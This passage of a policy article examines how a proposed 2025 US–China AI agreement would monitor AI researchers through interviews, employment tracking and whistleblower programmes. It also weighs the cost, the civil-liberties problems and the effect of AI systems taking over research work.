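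The number of people needed depends as much on the goal as on how skills are distributed. Cottier estimated that four people could be enough to replicate GPT-3, but matching today's leaders is much harder.

### Rules for researchers in the 2025 draft agreement

These numbers have a practical use in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Article VIII would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and would forbid countries from assisting prohibited research, for example by funding, teaching or publishing it.

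Article IX deals with the researchers themselves. Each country would set up an agency that keeps in touch with people working near the restricted topics, tells them what the rules cover and penalises violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report a restricted discovery that someone makes by accident. To reassure other countries, the draft suggests three ways of checking:

- American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work in a neighbouring area, possibly with the researcher's own government overseeing the interview.
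- Officials would monitor where these people are employed.
- American and Chinese auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

Inspectors in other fields already do similar work. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility, and that American regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors mostly ask about a particular site, whereas monitoring under Article IX would follow researchers from one job to the next.

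Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring employment. It was founded in 1994 and grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction. The centre tried to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work and in touch with scientists abroad, so they would have less reason to sell their skills to a country that wanted nuclear weapons.

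The centre is a better precedent for offering people jobs than for tracking them. Officials who help pay for scientists' work know where those scientists are, but a scientist could welcome the funding without accepting surveillance. The centre's founders worried about scientists with no income, whereas AI companies in 2024 were paying some of their hardest-to-find staff $1 million a year or more. Matching that salary would cost $150 million a year for Luan's 150 people and $5 billion for 5,000. Governments could afford either sum. Heath put the largest cloud companies' capital spending at over $340 billion for 2025, and $5 billion is about 1.5 percent of that. But money may not satisfy someone who mainly wants to build the most capable AI in the world.

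### Why watch people as well as chips?

Researchers are harder to find than large data centres, but there is reason to monitor them as well, because their research can make the limits on chips obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval.

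Barnett found that eight H100s are often enough to develop a new idea, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. If inspectors can't see the experiments, they may do better to watch the fairly small group of people who know which experiments to run. Testing an idea at scale takes more chips, so chip controls and checks on people would each cover part of the other's gaps.

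Annual interviews also look manageable for the middle range of estimates. If each interviewer saw one person a day for 200 days a year, 25 interviewers could cover 5,000 researchers, and 350 could cover all 70,000 conference attendees. Covering ten million people with basic technical knowledge would take 50,000 interviewers, which is hard to imagine.

Personnel checks are also available sooner than most technical ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on technology in or around the chips, and engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of it. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple and say all three methods have precedents, but rate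 their effectiveness as unclear. How well interviews work depends on whether people can lie without being caught, and how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

The number of people a project needs affects how well it can keep a secret. If each member independently has a two percent chance of reporting it, a project of 100 people has an 87 percent chance of exposure. The chance falls to 33 percent for 20 people and 18 percent for ten. By the earlier calculation, ten or 20 people may be enough to cover the necessary skills, so whistleblowing alone would probably miss many small projects. Rewards could make members more likely to report. Scher points to an American programme for reporting financial crimes that gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

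A ban could also work without catching many people. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort on it to between one and ten percent of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. He calls this estimate speculative. Among 5,000 staff, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people, enough for several teams of 20 if they could find one another and get enough chips.

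All of these checks work less well against a government that has decided to cheat, because it can choose people it trusts, protect them from foreign inspectors and punish anyone who talks. Employment records might still show that several well-known researchers had taken jobs that nobody would describe, which would at least give other countries a reason to ask questions.

### Civil liberties

The proposal would put thousands of people under some degree of surveillance because of what they know, though nearly all of them would be innocent. Suppose officials screen 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 are secretly doing prohibited work. A method that catches 80 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags five percent of the innocent would flag 16 violators and 999 innocent people. Scher's list of possible checks includes polygraphs, though he notes that scientists have not shown them to be reliable for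 screening. He suggests that even a weak signal could justify further investigation, but in this example about 98 percent of the people investigated would be innocent.

Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the system, but reply that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarianism because one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They also argue that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. The comparison will persuade only readers who think that superintelligence is likely and that an agreement would prevent it. For other readers, existing government surveillance is a reason to be wary of giving governments more power.

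If officials from a researcher's own government sat in on an interview, they could protect the researcher from pressure by foreign officials, but a researcher who knew about that government's secret project would be unlikely to mention it. A private interview would make it easier to report a violation, but also easier for the interviewers to threaten or recruit the researcher. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers, and Scher suggests extending it to their families, but asylum would help only if they could all leave the country.

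Severe penalties could also discourage people from coming forward. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A researcher who discovers a forbidden improvement by accident is supposed to report it, but might keep quiet for fear that officials would not believe them. U.S. courts might also strike down limits on publishing and teaching. The government dropped a 1979 case over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether such knowledge can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

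### People who aren't on the list

Officials would probably start with the known staff of leading companies, but that list would become outdated if training continued elsewhere. In the growth example, 807 experts would be active after five years, and only about 89 of them would be from the original 150. A list that nobody updated would therefore cover 11 percent of active experts. DeepSeek shows how large the gap could be, since a list made in 2022 would probably not have included employees of a Chinese hedge fund or the students who later joined them.

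The ban on teaching would slow this growth. The number of experts would fall from 150 to the same 89 if the ban worked perfectly, nobody taught themselves, and one expert in ten still left each year. Those who remained would probably lose some of their skill through disuse. But people could still read everything already published, and the draft allows approved training runs up to 10²⁴ FLOP, which would let people keep practicing many of the same skills.

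The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also well below the frontier, so many more people could break it than could build a frontier model. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model uses about 23 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The project had ten full-time staff. Luan's figure of 150 therefore leaves out many of the people who would need watching under this draft. They include people at open projects and universities, as well as anyone who could find a much more efficient way to train a small model. Some of them may never have worked on a large run.

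### If AI systems do the research

Monitoring people makes sense only while people do most of the work. If AI agents supplied four of the eight skills in the example, the chance that a team of five had the remaining skills it needed would be 48 percent, up from 23 percent when the team must supply all eight. Projects could then use smaller teams, so officials would have fewer people to interview and there would be fewer who might report a violation.

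Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He thinks this would make verification harder in one way, because a model is easy to copy and much harder to detect than a researcher, especially if it can run on consumer hardware. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than doing the same to people. His list of measures therefore includes checking what models are doing on declared chips and preventing the development or spread of models that can do AI research.

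Scher and colleagues want to stop development before models can do AI researchers' work, partly because controls would otherwise have to cover the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Judging by OpenAI's automated research intern, there is little time left to do so. A later agreement could still include interviews with researchers, but it would also have to account for every copy of any model that could do their work.
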